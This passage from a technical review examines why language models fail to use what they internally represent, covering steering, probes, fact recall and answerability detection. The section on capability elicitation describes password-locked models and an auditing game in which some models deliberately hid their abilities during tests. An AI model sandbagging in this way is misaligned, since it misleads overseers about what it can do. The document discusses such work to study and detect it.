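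Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw in their program doesn't bias the steering results, because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But they also used the program's labels to build the steering direction. If about half of the "missed" hazards were in fact detected but described in different wording, the direction partly separates two ways of phrasing advice, and steering along it may have changed Qwen's phrasing more than its judgement.

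They also report that this direction separates detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and infer that the model "knows that it knows". However, they describe computing the direction from the same 144 hazards and mention no held-out set for this figure. Each state contains 3,584 numbers, so a direction computed this way could separate the 144 cases quite well even if they were divided into two groups at random.

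Training and testing the probe on the written cases alone would remove the difference in source. To settle the matter, researchers would need pairs of cases by one author that differ in a single decisive detail. For example, a patient might ask about taking ibuprofen while on a blood thinner in one case and an antihistamine in the other. The test pairs should involve drugs that never appear in the training pairs, so that the probe can't rely on drug names it has already seen labelled as dangerous. Physicians, not a list of phrases, should judge the replies. If the probe still identified the hazards missing from Qwen's replies, and an untrained network and a text-only classifier did not, there would be good evidence that Qwen had represented the danger internally but failed to report it.

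### When steering should work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a check that researchers can run before they try to steer. It takes the activations at a middle layer, applies the model's own output step to them as if that layer were the last, and records how often the correct token ranks first. This technique is known as the logit lens. The check works because the output step is roughly linear:

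*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*)

Here *C* is the output step, *h* is the state and *d* is the steering direction. Adding *d* makes the desired token more likely if *C*(*d*) gives that token a high score. It won't help if *C*(*d*) favours unrelated tokens, however well a probe can read the concept.

Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each. In five models, the rank correlation between the best logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Probe accuracy did not predict whether steering would work. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe scored above 93% at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" worked at layer 22, where the logit-lens accuracy was 0.20, but had no effect at layer 13, where it was 0.

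Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a nonlinear probe can't detect the concept, no steering method should work. If a nonlinear probe detects it but the logit lens doesn't, adding a direction should fail, though a more complex edit might succeed. If the logit lens detects it, adding a direction should work. Geography questions in Gemma fit the second case, since a nonlinear probe reached 100% while the logit lens never got above 28%.

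The correlation comes partly from concepts that score near zero and barely respond to steering. Without these concepts, it falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays at 0.84 or higher in three others. All the answers were single tokens, so the check is hard to apply to triage, where replies are free text. Even on the hazards Qwen detected, words such as "emergency" and "911" ranked around 13,000th out of 152,064 tokens on average. That low rank is only weak evidence against steering, because Basu and colleagues measured it just before the reply began, and a free-text reply can open with almost anything.

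Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had no more success with medical exam questions. Liu studied questions that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these wrong answers from other wrong answers 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu then tried 29 combinations of steering direction, layer and strength. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions, and one direction lowered it by 12.1 percentage points.

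The edits did affect the model. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, and in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38–56% of the answers. Liu attributes the weak corrections to heavy overlap between the direction for this type of error and directions the model needs for its reasoning. Deleting the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. A small network trained to make a more flexible, nonlinear edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong.

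The probe was weak, however, and knowing that an answer is probably wrong isn't enough to correct it, because that doesn't reveal which other option is right. Liu's result is therefore poor evidence about cases where the correct answer itself is decodable. Such a signal is better suited to deciding when to withhold an answer. When Liu used a related probe to keep only the 60% of answers it rated most reliable, accuracy on those rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy over all the questions by 7.4 points, but required ten times as much computation.

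The direction that encodes a decoded fact may not control the behaviour even when the fact is relevant, as with calendar dates. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave models requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items. The model had to act on an item or ask a question. The prompts came in pairs with identical requests, and only the list determined whether the request was ambiguous. Four of the five models asked an unnecessary question on 84–90% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so on 36%.

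The researchers trained one probe to decode whether the request was ambiguous and a second to decode whether the model was about to ask a question. In the first four models, the ambiguity probe usually classified the request as clear even when the model then asked. In the two models where they tried setting this signal to "clearly unambiguous", the change stopped at most 1 of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma 2 2B. Changing the activations along the second probe's direction turned 72–100% of unnecessary questions into actions across the five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, 95% of the resulting actions were on the right item.

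Those high rates required pushing the activations well past their typical level in runs where the model acted. Moving them only to that level changed 12–20% of the decisions in four models and 75% in Phi-4, while random directions at the same layers changed none. In Gemma, a direction that separated instructions to always ask from instructions to never ask changed all 76 decisions at the milder setting, compared with 9 for the probe's direction. The effective direction in Gemma may control the form of the reply rather than a decision based on the request. The evidence from the harmless change to the ambiguity signal has the same weakness as the date experiments, because the model may have stored the same fact elsewhere.

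Unlike the other four models, Phi-4 had an ambiguity signal much closer to the borderline when it asked unnecessarily than when it acted, so its mistakes seem to reflect real uncertainty about the request. A better representation of ambiguity might help Phi-4, but would probably do little for the others.

These experiments suggest some reasons why steering might fail in triage even if Qwen represents the danger. In them, the agent had to begin its reply with one of two words, so steering at a single position could determine the outcome. Qwen's triage replies, by contrast, ran to as many as 300 tokens, and the right advice depended on the hazard.

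### What a few training examples can reveal

Fine-tuning is another way to look for unused abilities. If a model fails at a task and a handful of training examples fixes the failure, the model probably had most of the skill already, and training only changed whether the model used it.

Checking this inference requires models whose hidden skills are known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, because each answer is a single letter,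 which contains little information and is easy to memorize.

The number of examples needed to unlock a skill also depends on how it was locked. In one experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. There is therefore no fixed number of examples below which successful unlocking proves that the model already had the skill.

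Steering works as well as fine-tuning in some locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a fixed edit to the activations recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven of them. Training left the skill in these models intact but put it behind a switch, which may be why one edit can release it. It is still unknown whether the method works on skills that become hidden without deliberate training.

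The number of examples is only a rough measure of how much training supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring it in bits:

EDL = Σᵢ (*ℓᵢ* − *L*)

The loss *ℓᵢ* is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer for example *i* just before training on it. *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A model that starts by guessing at random among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question. If training on one example brings its loss on new questions to 0, the total is 2 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily to 0 over 500 examples, the total is about 500 bits. The first pattern suggests that the model already had the skill and training only brought it into use, while the second suggests that the model learned the skill during training.

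A small amount of training data can still teach something new. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule. If a task follows one of 1,024 possible rules and a worked example fits only one, that example provides 10 bits of information. A model that could already carry out all the rules would then succeed at once, even if it had never connected any of them to this task. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself. A single demonstration may be hundreds of tokens long, so it can contain a lot of instruction.

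*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead an investigator. One team built five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every model that had hidden its abilities. But it also improved some of the honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Even with this method, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly.

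The demonstrations sometimes taught models new skills as well as releasing hidden ones. Oak, one of the dishonest models, improved by about 35 points on a set of computer security challenges after training, but by only 13 points when given the password. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, whether or not they had been hiding anything. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had just seen.

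Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this problem for facts. They studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous or unwanted information. They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. For example, learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one. Timing how quickly a model relearns the forgotten facts proves little, because nobody knows how long it would take to learn them from scratch.

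After this retraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the untaught facts. The retraining data didn't contain those answers, so they must have survived in the models' parameters, which means the forgetting methods had mostly created readout failures.

A similar experiment would be useful for triage because Basu and colleagues tested only changes made while the model was running. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen on drug interactions and privacy problems, then test it on obstetric emergencies and overdoses, along with benign cases to check for a general increase in false alarms. Better detection without more false alarms would suggest that Qwen could already recognize the hazards it wasn't trained on. The evidence would be weaker than for dates, because training on one kind of medical danger can improve detection of another.

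## Factual errors: facts never stored and facts not recalled

Deeb and Roger studied facts that training had deliberately made inaccessible. Models also fail to produce facts that nobody tried to remove, and outsiders can't probe the activations of most commercial models to find out why. Calderon and colleagues therefore built WikiProfile, a test that uses only a model's answers. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

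One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To check whether a model has stored it, the researchers use two prompts that contain the opening of the band's Wikipedia article. One stops just before Paterson's name for the model to continue. The other adds a question about who the bassist was. Both resemble the text from which the model probably learned the fact.

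To check whether the model can recall the fact, they ask it four questions without showing it the article. Two ask for the bassist, in different words. The other two reverse this, naming Paterson and asking for the band. The model answers each question eight times, and *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers among those a grading model marks correct or incorrect.

- The fact counts as encoded if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with the article.
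- The fact counts as known if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without the article.

The researchers test recall with and without thinking, which means letting the model write intermediate text before it answers. They test encoding only without thinking, so that the model can't reason its way to an answer it never stored. Depending on the results, the Paterson fact gets one of five profiles:

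| Profile | Names Paterson when given the article | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last case, the model may have inferred the answer from other facts, or the encoding test may have missed a fact the model had stored.

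### Results for 13 models

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 73% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 66% | 13% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 45% | 19% | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
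| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 44% | 20% | 19% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 41% | 15% | 28% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 7% | 33% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 0.5% | 13% | 4% |

The last column covers only the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly, and gives the share it recalled with thinking. The other columns are shares of all facts.

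Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered 42–64% of such facts in the seven models trained to think before answering. The other six models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, recovered 4–34%.

Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

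Reversed questions were also harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 83% of its encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74%. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. The gap disappeared when the researchers offered four possible answers. Nine models did better on the reversed multiple-choice questions than on the ordinary ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions and could recognize it but not recall it.

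Multiple-choice questions can be easier for other reasons, though. The reversed question about Paterson asks which band he formed with three members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out from the question alone. A vague association between Paterson and Love and Money may then be enough to pick the right band, even if it is too weak for the model to produce the name without seeing the options.

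### Does the test exaggerate recall failures?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. This favours a finding of recall failure. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task about any fact, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. These figures resemble the results for the strongest models, even though the article has no effect on this hypothetical model's chance of passing.

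The same arithmetic can produce the contrast between rare and popular facts. If a model has a 96% chance of passing each task for popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones, it encodes nearly 100% of the popular facts and knows 85% of them, while it encodes 99% of the rare facts and knows 63%. In practice, a model's answers to questions about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effect smaller. But GPT-5's results on ordinary and reversed questions were only weakly linked. It passed both for 65% of its encoded facts, compared with the 61% (0.83 × 0.74) expected if the results were independent.

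The paper's robustness checks partly address this concern. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 99% left encoding nearly complete in the strongest models, so their success with the article was consistent rather than lucky. The higher pass mark also increased the number of recall failures. Changing the wording of the questions had no significant effect on success rates in any of 104 comparisons, although two wordings with equal success rates could still fail on different facts. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of answers.

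None of these checks replaces the rule of "at least one" against "all four", but the ordinary questions alone give a rough idea of how much the rule matters. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for 35% of its encoded facts, but failed an ordinary question for only 17%. Dropping the reversed questions roughly halves its recall failures. The remaining failures affect about 16% of all facts, compared with the 5% that GPT-5 hadn't encoded. A cleaner test would compare a single ordinary question with the same question placed after the article, since the two differ only in the added text.

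The article might also contain clues. The passages average 116 words, and the one about Love and Money includes the band's home city and the names of its other members. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that would be hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that most passages don't give the answer away. A stronger model could still guess better from the same clues. Passages about events after a model's training data ends would measure this guessing directly, since the model can't have stored the answers.

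Comparing a model's answers with and without thinking provides evidence that doesn't depend on the uneven rule, because the model faces the same four questions both times. In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly on almost every attempt, so it probably did more than vary their answers until one happened to be right. In the Gemma models, step-by-step prompting reduced that number, which suggests that it mostly added variety. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that the models trained to think hadn't encoded. The comparison with encoded facts is weaker than it looks, because the unencoded facts are probably more obscure, and Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 of them.

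### One error, several diagnoses

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge differently in *Inside-Out*, the source of the Volvo B58 example. They collect right and wrong answers to a question and compute *K*, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. *K* is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as misses.

They compute *K* separately for external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities, and for an internal score, which comes from a probe on its activations. If the internal *K* is clearly higher than the best external one, the model has hidden knowledge. The bus question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. The probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was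 correct was higher for the right answer in five pairs, and the probe's score was higher in all eight.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The average internal *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external *K*. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

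In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked models each question six times. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and they excluded the cases in between. They then changed the prompt and looked for new errors on the known facts. Models got 4–24% of these wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Prompts that began with wrong answers to other questions caused the largest increases in errors, but even a request for factual answers caused some. With that request, Gemma 2 9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon" instead of a "pentahedron".

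These methods can disagree about the same error. *Inside-Out* classes Gemma's answer of "BMW" to the bus question as a case of hidden knowledge. Simhi and colleagues would almost certainly call it ignorance, because a model that never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts is very unlikely to write it in six. WikiProfile's diagnosis would depend on whether Gemma could complete an article about the bus. Simhi and colleagues count the pentahedron answer as an error despite knowledge, but *Inside-Out* and WikiProfile would probably record no error, because both use ordinary questions and Gemma answers this one reliably when asked normally.

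A fact can also be in a model's parameters without being in its activations. Suppose GPT-5 can complete the article about Love and Money but can't name the bassist when asked. The question may never have brought Paterson's name into its activations, which would be a representation failure on this prompt even though the model has stored the fact. Or the name may have been in the activations but the model gave a different one, which would be a readout failure. WikiProfile can't distinguish these cases. The probe in *Inside-Out* does examine activations, but it tests recognition, and seeing the answer may itself bring the stored fact into the activations.

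### Supplying the first token

To find where recall fails, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

The first token is also a clue to the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris after learning that it starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer. They gave the model each question with its own correct first token and, separately, with its partner's, which was wrong for that question. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability, and used only questions for which the correct token was not among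 the model's leading candidates.

If the token were only a clue, the model should continue "P" for Paris and "L" for London with similar confidence. Four models were more confident when continuing from the right token 60–67% of the time, against 50% by chance. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 15% correctly unaided and 30% when given the correct token. Choosing the continuation in which the model was more confident gave 25% correct answers. Choosing at random would have given about 15%, because the wrong token almost never led to a right answer. The models therefore held some relevant information, but with a preference of only 60–67%, many correct answers could still be lucky guesses.

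This information is hard to use without already knowing the answer. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions. But the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one, so the search helped little.

### Facts in the prompt

Some false statements are about information in the prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call these procedural hallucinations. In one of their tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1. There are about 50 possible values, so random guessing is right about 2% of the time.

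With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. Most of its errors were other values from the list, and a probe of the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of those cases. With 512 tokens, the model got nothing right and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. The 256-token result points mainly to readout failures. On most errors at 512 tokens, the right value may no longer have reached the final layer, or the probe may have missed it.

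Karim and colleagues express the difference as a ratio:

*η* = *I*(*V*; *Y*) / *I*(*V*; *H*)

*V* is the right value, *H* is the final state and *Y* is the model's choice from the list. The numerator is how much information the model's choice carries about the right value, and the denominator is how much its final state carries. If *η* is close to 0, the state contains the information but the choice reflects little of it. Accuracy alone can't show this, because wrong answers, like the wrong scores in Ravulapalli and Chadha's example, can still identify the right value.

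The researchers also copied activations from the model's successful runs into its failed runs. Late attention layers tended to restore the right value, while late feed-forward blocks corrupted it. This fits Bai and Mehrotra's finding that suppressing some late feed-forward blocks improved counting.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. But repetition makes the information easier to find as well as easier to use, so this improvement doesn't show that the original errors were readout failures. Repetition also failed in one of the hardest conditions, where Llama 3.2 3B had largely stopped giving answers from the list.

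### Repairs for facts the model never stored

Larger Gemma 3 models stored more facts and directly recalled a larger share of the facts they stored. Between the 1B and 27B models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%. Of the facts they had encoded, the 1B model directly recalled 6%, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Calderon and colleagues argue that size improves storage more than recall, because the share of all facts that were encoded but not directly recalled rose from 13% to 40%. But that share rose because the larger models had encoded far more facts, even though they recalled a larger proportion of them.

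With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored the fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a common way to reduce hallucinations. Retrieval should also help with facts the model has stored but fails to recall, because in WikiProfile, a passage that doesn't contain the answer is often enough for a model to produce it. The model may still misread the passage, as procedural hallucinations show. When no document is available, the model can say it doesn't know, although training that rewards guessing discourages this.

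According to *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and others found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate about facts it knew before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reviews earlier studies in which the problem grew with the proportion of new facts in the training data. One of these studies found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

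*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning on new facts to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42", a name that doesn't resemble a city's, didn't cause such mistakes, even when the training included many new facts. The model forgot more when the new facts overlapped more with the old ones.

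The paper proposes two remedies. Self-distillation penalizes the model during fine-tuning if its output probabilities drift too far from their earlier values. This allowed the model to learn new facts while keeping the old ones. If fine-tuning is meant to teach a task rather than new facts, developers can instead freeze some of the parameters, which reduced hallucinations without harming task performance.

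New data can therefore fix one representation failure and cause errors elsewhere. Those errors may be readout failures, because *Inside-Out* cites some evidence suggesting that a fine-tuned model can still represent facts it no longer produces. Deeb and Roger's retraining method could test whether they are.

### Repairs for facts the model can't recall

Changing the prompt is the easiest option. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text. It corrected 9–51% of the errors the model made when it knew the answer, but only 1–3% of those it made when it didn't. This difference is partly due to how they selected the two groups. The first contained questions the model had answered correctly every time with another prompt, and the second contained questions it had never answered correctly.

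*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) investigated why thinking helps even when a question requires no logical steps. One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. On a second set, the scores were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Filler therefore supplied most of the improvement on a single attempt. Writing the words only once helped less, so the model was benefiting from the extra computation. On a measure that emphasizes whether any of up to 100 attempts succeeds, filler scored lower than ordinary thinking, however long it was.

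The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking turned off. It named Birendra again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of facts helped more than filler of equal length.

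Since the model generates these facts itself, some are false. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was wrong. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Using only attempts whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. However, the fact-checker used web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

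Further training can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default models don't reason about factual questions as well as they can, and that reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers, teaches them to reason better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to direct answers. Afterwards, the model reliably gave correct answers that it had previously produced only occasionally, although the training supplied no new facts.

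This changes the model's training objective rather than the facts it stores, which seems to be the right repair for a readout failure. But it works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, some right answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so such training would have nothing to reward in those cases, unless thinking first let the model produce some of them.

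## Made-up answers to unanswerable questions

A model can't store or recall a fact that doesn't exist. Norlandia is an invented country, so it has no capital, and nobody yet knows who will win an election in 2060. A model asked about either should say that it has no answer. Making up a capital for Norlandia is a representation failure if nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes Norlandia from Norway, and a readout failure if something does.

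One experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which have no knowable answer for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but Llama declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on answerable questions and the accuracy on unanswerable ones, so labeling every question answerable would score 50%.

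These figures suggest a huge readout failure, but Llama also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. Its failures weren't borderline cases either, since the unanswerable questions it answered lay, on average, slightly further to the unanswerable side of the probe's direction than those it declined. One possible reason is that some plainly unanswerable questions, such as whether money buys happiness, still invite discussion, and a reply can discuss them without inventing facts. The labels are also rough, since a small model judged which replies were refusals and a person checked only 15 of its judgements.

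### Can the wording give the questions away?

SelfAware's answerable questions come from existing trivia collections, while its unanswerable ones were written or gathered separately, so the two differ in vocabulary and style. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of each question. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97–0.99 for probes on the activations of five models. Much of what the probes detected could therefore be detected from the text alone.

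Wagner tried two ways around this problem. One was to train a probe on SelfAware and test it on questions about real and invented countries. These questions share little vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable questions. The AUROC fell to 0.76, and to 0.64 when Wagner trained on the country questions and tested on SelfAware. Wagner ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B.

The other was to use CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Such a question might ask why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Both kinds come from the same forum, and the word-based classifier scored only 0.59. Trained probes scored 0.69–0.73, and a simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, scored 0.74–0.78. The models' confidence in their own answers scored 0.50–0.58, close to guessing. When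 asked directly whether the assumption was sound, four of the models scored 0.64–0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43. The activations contain information that the answers don't reflect, but much less than the 97.4% suggests.

Researchers have been looking for this signal since at least *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), which trained linear classifiers on models' final hidden layers. How well a detector works on new questions depends on how researchers build it. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), a trained classifier's performance dropped by an average of 30.2% on unseen datasets, compared with 7.4% for a single direction.

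Detecting that a question has no answer is also different from detecting that the model doesn't know the answer. Wagner's answerability signal barely distinguished answerable questions that models got right from those they got wrong. To avoid inventing answers, a model needs both kinds of information.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Whether a model recognizes the name in a question is one clue to whether it knows the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active almost only on known entities and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The second was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown"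 and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

The features came from the pretrained model, but they also affected refusals in the version fine-tuned for chat. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. However, the vectors they added were about twice as long as the original activations, and strengthening the feature could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player.

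Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name suppresses the default refusal, so Claude says that he plays basketball. Claude says it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, whose name doesn't suppress the refusal. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, Claude named a sport for Batkin too, such as chess.

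Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes some hallucinations to misfires of this circuit. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

This error is hard to classify. The circuit responded to the familiarity of Karpathy's name, but the decision to answer should have depended on whether Claude could name one of his papers. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude's internal state contained that information. If it didn't, this was a representation failure about the model's own knowledge, and a stronger link between name recognition and refusal wouldn't fix it.

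The circuit is also only part of the explanation. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Claude can also say "I don't know" to a question it can otherwise answer. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), it did so when told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27.

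### Recognizing an invention and refusing to answer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied why Gemma 2 2B makes up facts about things that don't exist. On 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones, a linear probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Many of the names were easy to spot, though, since the length of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% correctly.

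The researchers then compared a detection direction with a refusal direction, both built from rows of the output matrix. For the detection direction, they averaged the rows for five hesitant opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "Paris". For the refusal direction, they did the same with four words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", and four typical of ordinary answers, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, an angle of 78 to 83 degrees. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after.

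Galeone and colleagues treat this small, stable cosine as a sign that models learn detection and refusal separately. But the overlap between their word lists could produce it. "I" is on the cautious side of both directions, "The" is on the confident side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the output rows had the same length and were orthogonal, the cosine would be

(1/5 × 1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10/25 × 8/16) ≈ 0.11

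whatever the model had learned. Real output rows don't meet these conditions exactly, but the result is close to the reported 0.12.

Comparing the cosine before and after instruction tuning is also less informative than it looks, because the cosine depends only on the output matrix and so misses changes in the activations. Before tuning, the activations for real names lay 23.2 units further towards hesitation than those for invented names. After tuning, the activations for invented names lay 49.8 units further than those for real names.

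A direction computed from the activations themselves provides better evidence. It separated real from invented names perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and pushing activations along it made Gemma refuse less often.
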